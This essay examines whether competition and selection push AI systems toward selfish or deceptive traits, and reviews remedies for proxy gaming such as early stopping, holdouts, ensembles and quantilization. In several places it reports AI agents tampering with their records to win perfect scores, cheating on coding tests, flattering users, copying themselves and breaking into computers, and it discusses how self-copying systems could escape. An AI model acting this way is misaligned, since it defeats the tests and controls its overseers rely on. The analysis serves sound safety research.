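Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had already argued that ordinary competition between companies and armies could be enough to produce selfish AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, begins with three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- *Variation*. There will be many AI systems that differ from one another, because their owners want different things. One company may tell its agent not to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught.
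- *Inheritance*. Developers modify old systems, imitate successful ones and reuse data and training environments. New systems only have to resemble earlier ones, so exact copying isn't necessary.
- *Differential success*. People will adopt and copy some systems more than others.

These premises are hard to dispute, and the goblins are good evidence for the second. But many harmless products meet the same conditions, including web browsers, an example Hendrycks himself uses. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft based its replacement on the same technology as its rival, Chrome. Browsers varied, inherited features and competed for decades without developing any tendency to resist their users.

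The conclusion therefore depends on a fourth premise, that selfish systems do better. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything. He gives several reasons to accept this premise. An agent willing to break a rule when nobody is looking has more options than one that never breaks it. An agent can win customers by being useful or by only appearing useful. A system that a company depends on for its daily operations is more likely to be kept running than one that is easy to switch off. And an agent with more money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it.

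The first reason is incomplete, because breaking a rule can also be punished. Suppose a purchasing agent that lies to suppliers earns its owners a little more, and so leaves 5% more copies per generation than an honest one, but owners delete any copy they catch lying before it can leave descendants. The lying version spreads only if owners catch fewer than about 4.8% of its copies in each generation. If lying brings 20% more copies, the limit rises to about 17%. Hendrycks's premise is plausible where people seldom discover the deception and false where they usually do, so it can't hold for every kind of AI system.

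He also cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and were much more capable but much harder to understand. This supports the claim that developers will give up transparency for performance. It isn't evidence that the later systems were more selfish, although less transparency would make selfishness harder to spot.

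Hendrycks expects AI generations to pass extremely quickly, perhaps with thousands of changes an hour. That may be true of a program that rewrites itself, but the market for large models is slower. If each company releases a major model every four months and imitation goes no faster, a habit that starts in one system in 1,000 and brings 10% more copies each generation would take about 24 years to reach half of all systems. If it doubled the number of copies each generation, it would take a little over three years. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, also doubts the comparison with nature, because natural selection usually works on large populations with life cycles and a regular supply of new variants, and AI development seems to have little or none of these. Training selects much faster than the market does, but in training the developer chooses the score.

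### Dogs, cats and language models

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development is natural selection in a minimal sense that also covers dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the criteria. Wild animals look after themselves because those that didn't left fewer descendants, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding.

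Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Language models are fully domesticated, since GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 reproduced by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich therefore expect that, as long as people control copying, they will weed out models that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

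They do not equate "domesticated" with "safe", because people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI weapons for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources.

Their distinction answers Hendrycks's general argument, but people who control copying still have to select by what they can observe. Dairy breeders decided which bulls had offspring, yet their cows' fertility declined for decades. Boudry and Friederich quote Charles Darwin on this limit: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A developer who deletes every model that seems deceptive will keep honest models as well as models whose deceptions nobody notices.

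Boudry and Friederich consider a version of this objection in which a model understands how people will judge it and hides its selfish aims. They reply that such a model must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. Their reply counters the idea that selection creates schemers from nothing, but it doesn't rule out ordinary exploits, which require no aims. For example, a program evolved by GenProg passed a sorting test by returning an empty list, and its descendants would have passed too.

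The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program of self-modifying coding agents, is another example. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving closer to ecosystem selection. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the coding tests that determined which agents had offspring. His classification is right, but people's control over copying didn't stop one agent from getting a perfect score by tampering with its records.

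### Rare failures and leverage

Boudry summarised his case in a July 2026 letter to *PNAS*, "Domesticated, not feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong because people have to judge complex AI systems by their visible behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day. Comparing ten such models and keeping the best wouldn't help, because most of them would pass every test.

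Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders have nearly always worked without understanding the inner workings of what they bred. For thousands of years they selected dogs by appearance and behaviour, knowing nothing about genes. Breeding can therefore work without that understanding, but it can still produce nasty surprises. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

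Selection won't make a fault more common just because tests miss it. A fault that never appears in the tests neither helps nor harms a model's chances of being selected, so it will spread only if it comes with something that scores well. Anthropic's experiment with cheating on coding tests showed that this can happen. The reply in *PNAS* gives a good reason to distrust a clean test record, but the further claim that hidden faults accumulate needs evidence that those faults come with traits that score well.

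Müller and colleagues' second argument is that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. A system that can manipulate its operators might gain more access and eventually become able to copy itself with variations, which would make ecosystem selection possible. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities.

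A system that copies itself once is still far from sustaining a population. Each copy would have to make more than one further copy, on average, before somebody shut it down, and it would need expensive hardware to run on. But a capable system might overcome these obstacles by planning, so the slowness of blind evolution offers little reassurance about the first step.

Boudry thinks apparent deception in language models is imitation. The models learned from text by people, who often lie, so they write deceptively when the situation seems to call for it. In his view they have no stake in the outcome, because how well a model deceives anyone after release doesn't affect its future copies.

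That last claim is too strong, because test users' preference for the flattering version of GPT-4o helped decide which version millions of people received. It also doesn't matter much whether a habit began as imitation, since selection acts on any heritable habit that raises the score. Boudry adds that deception must be a disadvantage because companies retrain models when they notice it, but this applies only to the deception they notice.

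### What a drive to survive would need

A badly chosen proxy need not make AI systems want to survive. The false hint about the bus spread through the headlines because it brought in clicks. The headlines didn't develop any other way to avoid deletion, because the program chose which ones to delete by clicks alone. Likewise, when a developer picks a model by its test score and copies it from a stored file, resisting shutdown wouldn't help the model get copied unless it raised the score.

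Selection for survival would require models to differ in how well they stay in operation, and those differences would have to determine which models people copy. Some training tasks might come close to this, because if an agent gets no credit for an interrupted job, training could reward habits that prevent interruptions. A developer could remove that reward by leaving interrupted jobs out of the score.

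Boudry doesn't think a desire for survival or dominance will appear just because systems get smarter. He notes that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example shows that a system can become more skilled without becoming disobedient. But it is better evidence about motives than about control, because a chess program can only choose moves and so has no way to interfere with its owner or its evaluator. An agent that can run commands and send messages does have a way to interfere, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

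He also says that a desire for survival would have to be programmed in or evolve through blind selection. He estimates that this selection would take thousands of generations in one essay and millions in the other, without deriving either figure. Estep, who is similarly sceptical, thinks that current models which seem to protect themselves are probably copying human behaviour from their training text, and that nobody has identified a clear mechanism that would produce a real disposition to survive.

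If self-copying systems escaped, Müller and colleagues expect that imperfect attempts to remove them would select for the ones that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Ofria saw a small example of this when his digital organisms evolved to look slow when he tested them. Boudry accepts this and thinks an escape is likely at some point, but he doubts that it would be catastrophic, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

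The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks. Boudry and Friederich had listed most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they don't vary as they spread. A long record of containing programs that mostly stay the same is little evidence that we could contain programs that would change under pressure. The two sides nevertheless want similar policies on copying. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete control of it, and Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents.

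### Customers as breeders

Developers and the market both shape the selection of most commercial AI. A company usually controls which models exist, but its customers influence the choice through what they use and pay for.

| How a version spreads | What makes it spread | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer picks it in testing | Test scores | The developer |
| A company offers it as a service | Use and revenue, as the company weighs them | The company |
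| People download and adapt it | Appeal to many separate users | Nobody completely, though each new copy needs a person |
| It copies itself | Success at making copies that last | Anyone who can find and remove every copy |

Müller and colleagues argued in *Evolvable AI* that others can later undo a company's careful selection. A developer may choose a docile model, but platforms that build on it may prefer versions that hold people's attention, and other users may want versions that get past filters. With *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, these later choices can shape copies the developer no longer controls.

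Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced dog breeds and crop varieties through thousands of separate decisions, without a central plan. He also thinks AI systems are less likely to all develop the same bad trait because people want different things from them.

That is probably right about dominance, which few customers want. It is less reassuring about traits that suit almost every customer's way of judging, because customers with different aims can still miss the same faults. A lawyer, a student and a programmer need different work from an AI system, but none of them can check all of it, so each may prefer a system that sounds confident and reports success.

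Boudry accepts that people may select AI systems for engagement, and that this could cause harm. He compares such systems to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and attributes the harm to people's pursuit of profit rather than to blind evolution. The distinction matters for deciding whom to sue or regulate, but it matters less to users, who get a product that exploits them either way.

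Whether markets reward safe products depends on what buyers can see. Boudry and Friederich give aviation as a case where competition and safety improved together. Airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes, which are public and can ruin a company. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say that such progress requires strict regulation, legal liability or customers who care about safety. An AI user who gets a plausible but false answer may never find out, so AI companies face less pressure to prevent ordinary errors than airlines do to prevent crashes. Alchian's argument about profit implies that the market will keep whatever is profitable, including practices whose harm costs the company nothing.

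The GPT-4o case is the clearest evidence of users' influence, which continued after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users were so attached to the older model that the company restored it for paying customers. The model didn't need a drive to survive for users to bring it back. Hendrycks's point that people will keep a system they depend on seems correct here, although OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

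There is less evidence that revenue favours deception, and El and Zou's experiment with simulated customers didn't settle the question. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would follow real purchases and compare the honesty of systems that gained customers with that of systems that lost them. Boudry, however, cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition is improving alignment, since newer models score better on alignment tests. Those scores are proxies too, and the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that progress on one set of tests may not carry over to another.

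Estep suggests that the people who control AI systems already provide much of what a survival drive would. Companies protect their models from theft and interference, improve them, and buy more computing power and energy for them. They do this for their own benefit, but he thinks it could still gradually give AI control over important decisions. This is an interpretation rather than a measured effect, but it shows why a successful product can gain resources and protection without selfish aims.

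### From two categories to thresholds

Since real systems can combine features of both kinds of selection, a regulator would need some way to tell when one is moving towards the ecosystem end. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without people
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist from one version to the next
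- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting or retraining itself
- whether rewards, engagement, sales or success at evading controls affect which versions continue
- whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or similar means

The assessment covers the model and the whole system around it. Rana and Singh cite an agent that can revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. A developer who tested only the underlying model could miss changes the agent later made to itself.

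They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories, tools, reward models and adapted versions each system came from. They also propose conditions for release: an agent should not be able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and its developers should be able to revoke any version. Independent logs should record risky actions, and tests should check that the agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

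These are clearer than a general warning about evolution, but most are prohibitions rather than measurements. Rana and Singh don't say how much variation or persistence is too much, or how to combine the five properties into a decision. An ordinary coding assistant with saved notes, regular updates, paying customers and internet access could already have four of the five. Only self-copying would then distinguish it from a feral system. One possible measure is the average number of lasting copies that each copy makes without a person's approval, since a population can't sustain itself if that number stays below one.

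A low number would not mean that the developer was selecting for the right thing. The goblin habit spread through OpenAI models that couldn't copy themselves. Lineage records might have helped the company trace the habit sooner, but only after someone had noticed it.

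## What keeps a selection process close to its goal?

Anyone who controls copying can reduce the problems caused by a flawed score. Most known methods either weaken selection or add information that the score lacks, and each has a drawback.

### Stopping early

In the example of the false hint about the reader's bus, the damage depends on how many headlines the site tests. The winner's average goal value peaks at about 1.4 when the site tests about 60 headlines per story, and is below zero at 1,000 headlines. Stopping at 60 would avoid most of the harm, but the winners' click counts keep rising after that, so the manager can't tell from clicks when to stop.

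A machine learning program that trains too long on a fixed set of examples starts to learn their accidental quirks and does worse on new examples, which is called *overfitting*. Engineers routinely limit this by setting some examples aside, testing the program on them during training, and stopping when the results get worse. In a 2022 essay, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that institutions overfit to their proxies in the same way and could also stop early. For instance, a funder could leave little time between a call for proposals and the deadline, so that applicants send what they have instead of polishing it for the reviewers.

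Sohl-Dickstein thinks that effective optimisation of a proxy generally ends up worsening results on the real goal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised agents' behaviour for proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts, using small simulated worlds such as a grid where an agent looks for the exit. The true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments.

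The stopping rule requires an estimate of the angle between proxy and goal, much like the angle in Braganza's model. At first, the agent can change its behaviour in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. Later, limits on its possible behaviour restrict the directions it can take, and each further change raises the proxy by less. If the angle is at most 30 degrees, the rule stops the agent when the gain per unit of change has fallen to half its maximum, because further changes would worsen some goal within 30 degrees of the proxy.

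The rule prevented the decline in every run, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any goal within the angle could suffer, even though most would still have improved. If the estimated angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no rule.

For language models, stopping early can mean picking the best of fewer answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) developed a method that uses true scores for a sample of answers to find the number of answers at which true quality peaks. They claim that quality has at most one turning point as the number grows, but that can't be right for every goal. If the good answers are those with middling or nearly the highest proxy scores, quality can fall, recover and fall again, and a developer who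 stopped at the first fall would stop too soon.

### A second evaluator, and how it wears out

Stopping at the right moment requires a measurement other than the score. The usual choice is a *holdout*, a set of test cases not used in training. A holdout becomes less reliable each time someone acts on its results.

Suppose 101 programs guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each gets about half right, and the best gets about 54%. An engineer who sees only their scores, not the correct answers, reverses every answer of the programs that scored below half and takes a majority vote of all 101 on each question. The combined program will get about 60% of these questions right, but only 50% of any new ones. It does better on the original questions because the 101 scores contain information about their correct answers.

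*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a procedure called Thresholdout to limit this leak. If a program does about as well on the holdout as on its training data, the engineer learns only that the two results are close. Otherwise she gets the holdout result with random noise added. The number of checks the holdout can support then grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of its size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter version that returns only yes or no, so the engineer doesn't learn how far off a failing program is.

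These guarantees protect against the chance quirks of one set of test cases, but not against a flaw in what the test measures. The false hint would attract clicks from new readers just as well as from the first ones. To catch it, the second evaluator has to measure something else, such as whether readers were glad they clicked.

The second evaluator also has to stay out of the selection. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to look slow because he deleted the ones that looked fast. The more often a developer uses the second evaluator to discard models, the more it becomes part of the score. It is better saved for rare decisions, such as whether to halt the whole process.

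### Several proxies in one score

A weighted index includes the extra measurement in the score. Suppose the site adds a reader survey that measures usefulness, with an error that is as large as the error in clicks and independent of it. The false hint adds 6 to the click score but lowers the survey result by 3, so it raises the average of the two by 1.5. With 10,000 headlines, ten of which have the hint, an honest headline now wins about 95% of the time. The winner's average goal value is about 2.9, compared with -1.9 for clicks alone.

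The improvement depends on the survey having flaws that differ from the other measure's. If the hint also misled survey respondents and added 6 to both measures, it would still win nearly every time, with a goal value of about -1.7. The dairy index worked because it included the trait breeders had been losing. Facebook's points for likes and comments also formed an index, but they all measured engagement.

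Developers can also combine several reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites a finding that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, probably because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one when each had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, averaging did much better, and so did taking the lowest of their scores. An ensemble takes more computing time and memory, because the developer has to run every reward model on every answer.

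### Changing the metric

An exploit needs time to spread, so changing the metric can interrupt it. Suppose an exploit starts in one headline in 1,000 and doubles the number of copies a headline leaves. It needs about ten generations to reach half of all headlines. If the site switches from clicks to another metric after five, the exploit has reached only 3%, but it won't disappear unless the new metric penalises it. If the site later goes back to clicks, the exploit starts again from about 3% instead of 0.1%, so rotating among a few old metrics protects less than it seems to.

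Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds. In the first, pushing the language model far from its starting point drove its true score below zero. By the fourth, with a retrained reward model and a restarted language model, the true score stayed positive. But in every round, the reward model's scores began to diverge from the true scores once the language model had moved far enough.

Each round needed new judgements. Keeping the old ones as well worked best, so each reward model took more computation to train than the last. An organisation that keeps changing its metric also finds it harder to tell whether it is improving, because this year's figure measures something different from last year's.

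### Reading the winners

A person who inspects the winners can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. Strong selection brings exploits to the top, so an auditor who recognises them can find them faster there than in a random sample. In a set of 10,000 headlines, ten of which contain false hints, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including any of those ten, while the ten headlines with the most clicks include seven or eight of them.

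It doesn't do the same for gradual losses, such as the decline in the tomatoes' flavour. To detect those, an auditor has to compare the current generation with a saved sample of its ancestors, which is easier with software than with seed.

Audits take skilled people's time, and Anthropic already finds that people's capacity to review code limits how fast it can work. An auditor who decides what survives is also an evaluator, so exploits that fool her will pass every time.

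### Choosing at random from the top tenth

*Quantilization* weakens selection by choosing at random among the high scorers instead of always taking the highest. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how a quantilizer works. It ranks a trusted range of actions by score, such as those a person might plausibly take, and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

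The table applies this to 10,000 headlines, ten of which contain the false hint.

| How the site picks a headline | Share of the eligible headlines with the hint | Expected goal value |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the top 50% | 0.2% | 0.6 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 1.2 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 1.4 |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 77% | -1.5 |
| The highest score | nearly 100% | -1.9 |

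Picking at random from the top 10% makes any headline at most ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from all the headlines. Taylor used this to show that the expected harm from anything the score overlooks also rises at most tenfold. Here it rises from 0.003 points to 0.03. This limit holds even if the manager doesn't know that an exploit exists.

In return, she gives up most of what strong selection could achieve. If no headline had the hint, the top scorer would have an expected goal value of 2.72, and a random pick from the top 10% would have only 1.24. Testing ten headlines and taking the best limits the risk by the same factor of ten, but gives a slightly lower expected goal value, 1.05 when some headlines have the hint.

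*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people performing them. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy scores. In one task, the goal was to make a robot hop forward and the proxy was how far it leaned. A program trained to maximise the lean made the robot fall over.

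Quantilizers got a higher true reward than the maximising program in all three tasks, but in two of them, imitating all the recordings and ignoring the proxy worked somewhat better. In the hopping task, only the strictest quantilizer, which imitated the top 1%, clearly beat imitating all the recordings. Carey also shows that the theoretical guarantee requires a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. Quantilization therefore looks like a sensible precaution when the alternative is maximising a doubtful score, but the score is only worth using if it is informative.

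### Softer selection in robots and language models

A related method picks higher scorers more often than lower ones but doesn't always pick the top one. Khalaf and colleagues found that this can prevent the decline in a language model's true quality, although the developer again needs some true scores to decide how strongly to favor high scorers. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes making the reward estimates more pessimistic, which doesn't require retraining the reward model.

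In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested softer selection on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. At each step the model proposed 75 short movements, and a second simulator with deliberate errors scored them for safety and progress. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Safe completion, always taking the top score | Safe completion, best softer setting |
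|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in the positions of objects | 44.5% | 45.8% |

In this experiment, softer selection didn't reduce performance. With two of the three faulty simulators, it did better than taking the top score from an accurate simulator, which gave 49.8%. The accurate score covers only the next five control steps, so it is also a proxy for finishing the task. The evidence is modest because each figure comes from 600 attempts, so a gap of four points could be partly luck, and because the table gives the best of four settings, chosen by their results on the same tasks. No single setting was best for every type of error.

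Khattar and colleagues also changed the weights on safety and progress. In one badly affected group of tasks, this raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50. For the same type of error across 57 tasks, the rate of safe completions rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and it fell with an arm that responded too weakly.

Another of their tests shows a problem that softer selection and new weights can't fix. They excluded every movement that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, but the robot still chose unsafe ones. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five proposals per step to 161 with 75 proposals. The simulator had wrongly predicted that these movements were safe, so no rule based on its predictions could have removed them.

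### The same rule, repeated

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and selection over generations has the same weakness. Suppose the headline program keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring headlines out of 10,000 in each generation and copies each one ten times. Copies inherit the false hint, but everything else about them varies anew.

| Generation | Share with the hint before selection | Share among the survivors | Survivors' average goal value |
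|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10% | 95% | -2.7 |

A rule that is safe when used once is disastrous by the third generation. Each round has a tenfold limit, but the limits multiply to 100 after two rounds and 1,000 after three. To stay within a total limit of ten over ten generations, the program would have to keep the top 79% each time, and the survivors' average goal value would be only about 0.25.

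Gentler selection can slow the hint's spread but can't reverse it as long as the click score alone decides which headlines survive. The hint takes about nine rounds to appear in half of the survivors if half the headlines survive each round, and about 59 if 90% survive. Its share still rises in every round, because headlines with the hint are more likely to survive than those without it.

A check between generations can keep a selection process close to its goal. When the top 10% of headlines survive, the hint becomes ten times as common each generation while it is rare. If a check then removes 95% of the copies that have it, the hint becomes half as common instead. The check has to remove more than 90% of these copies to make the hint decline, or more than 50% if half the headlines survive. A weaker check is therefore enough when selection is gentler, but gentler selection can't replace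 the check.

The timing of the checks also matters. An editor who reads 44 random survivors has about a one-in-three chance of seeing the hint after the first round and a 99% chance after the second. By the third, the hint will have taken over. Once she finds it, she can trace its copies and change the score so that it no longer rewards the hint, which also protects later generations.

### Would people judge better without metrics?

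People's unaided judgement is often worse than a crude formula, so dropping the metric and letting people decide may not be safer. In 2000, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared expert judgement with formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

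Judgement can also be unfair in ways that a test exposes. In 2016, the economists David Card and Laura Giuliano described a large American school district that had relied on parents and teachers to suggest children for its gifted programme. When the district began testing all second-graders, many more poor, Black and Hispanic children got places, although the standard for admission hadn't changed.

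These findings strongly support using metrics, but give less support for selecting hard on them. A formula that predicts well may stop doing so once people try to raise its output, and a school test would become less fair if richer parents started paying for practice. Human judgement also sometimes catches problems that don't show up in the metrics, as when OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off.

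Dropping the metric doesn't end the selection, however. If an editor picks headlines by instinct, her taste becomes the evaluator, and headlines that exploit it will spread in the same way. Her taste is also harder for others to check than a click count. Some losses, like the Holsteins' declining fertility, are too gradual to notice without measuring them.
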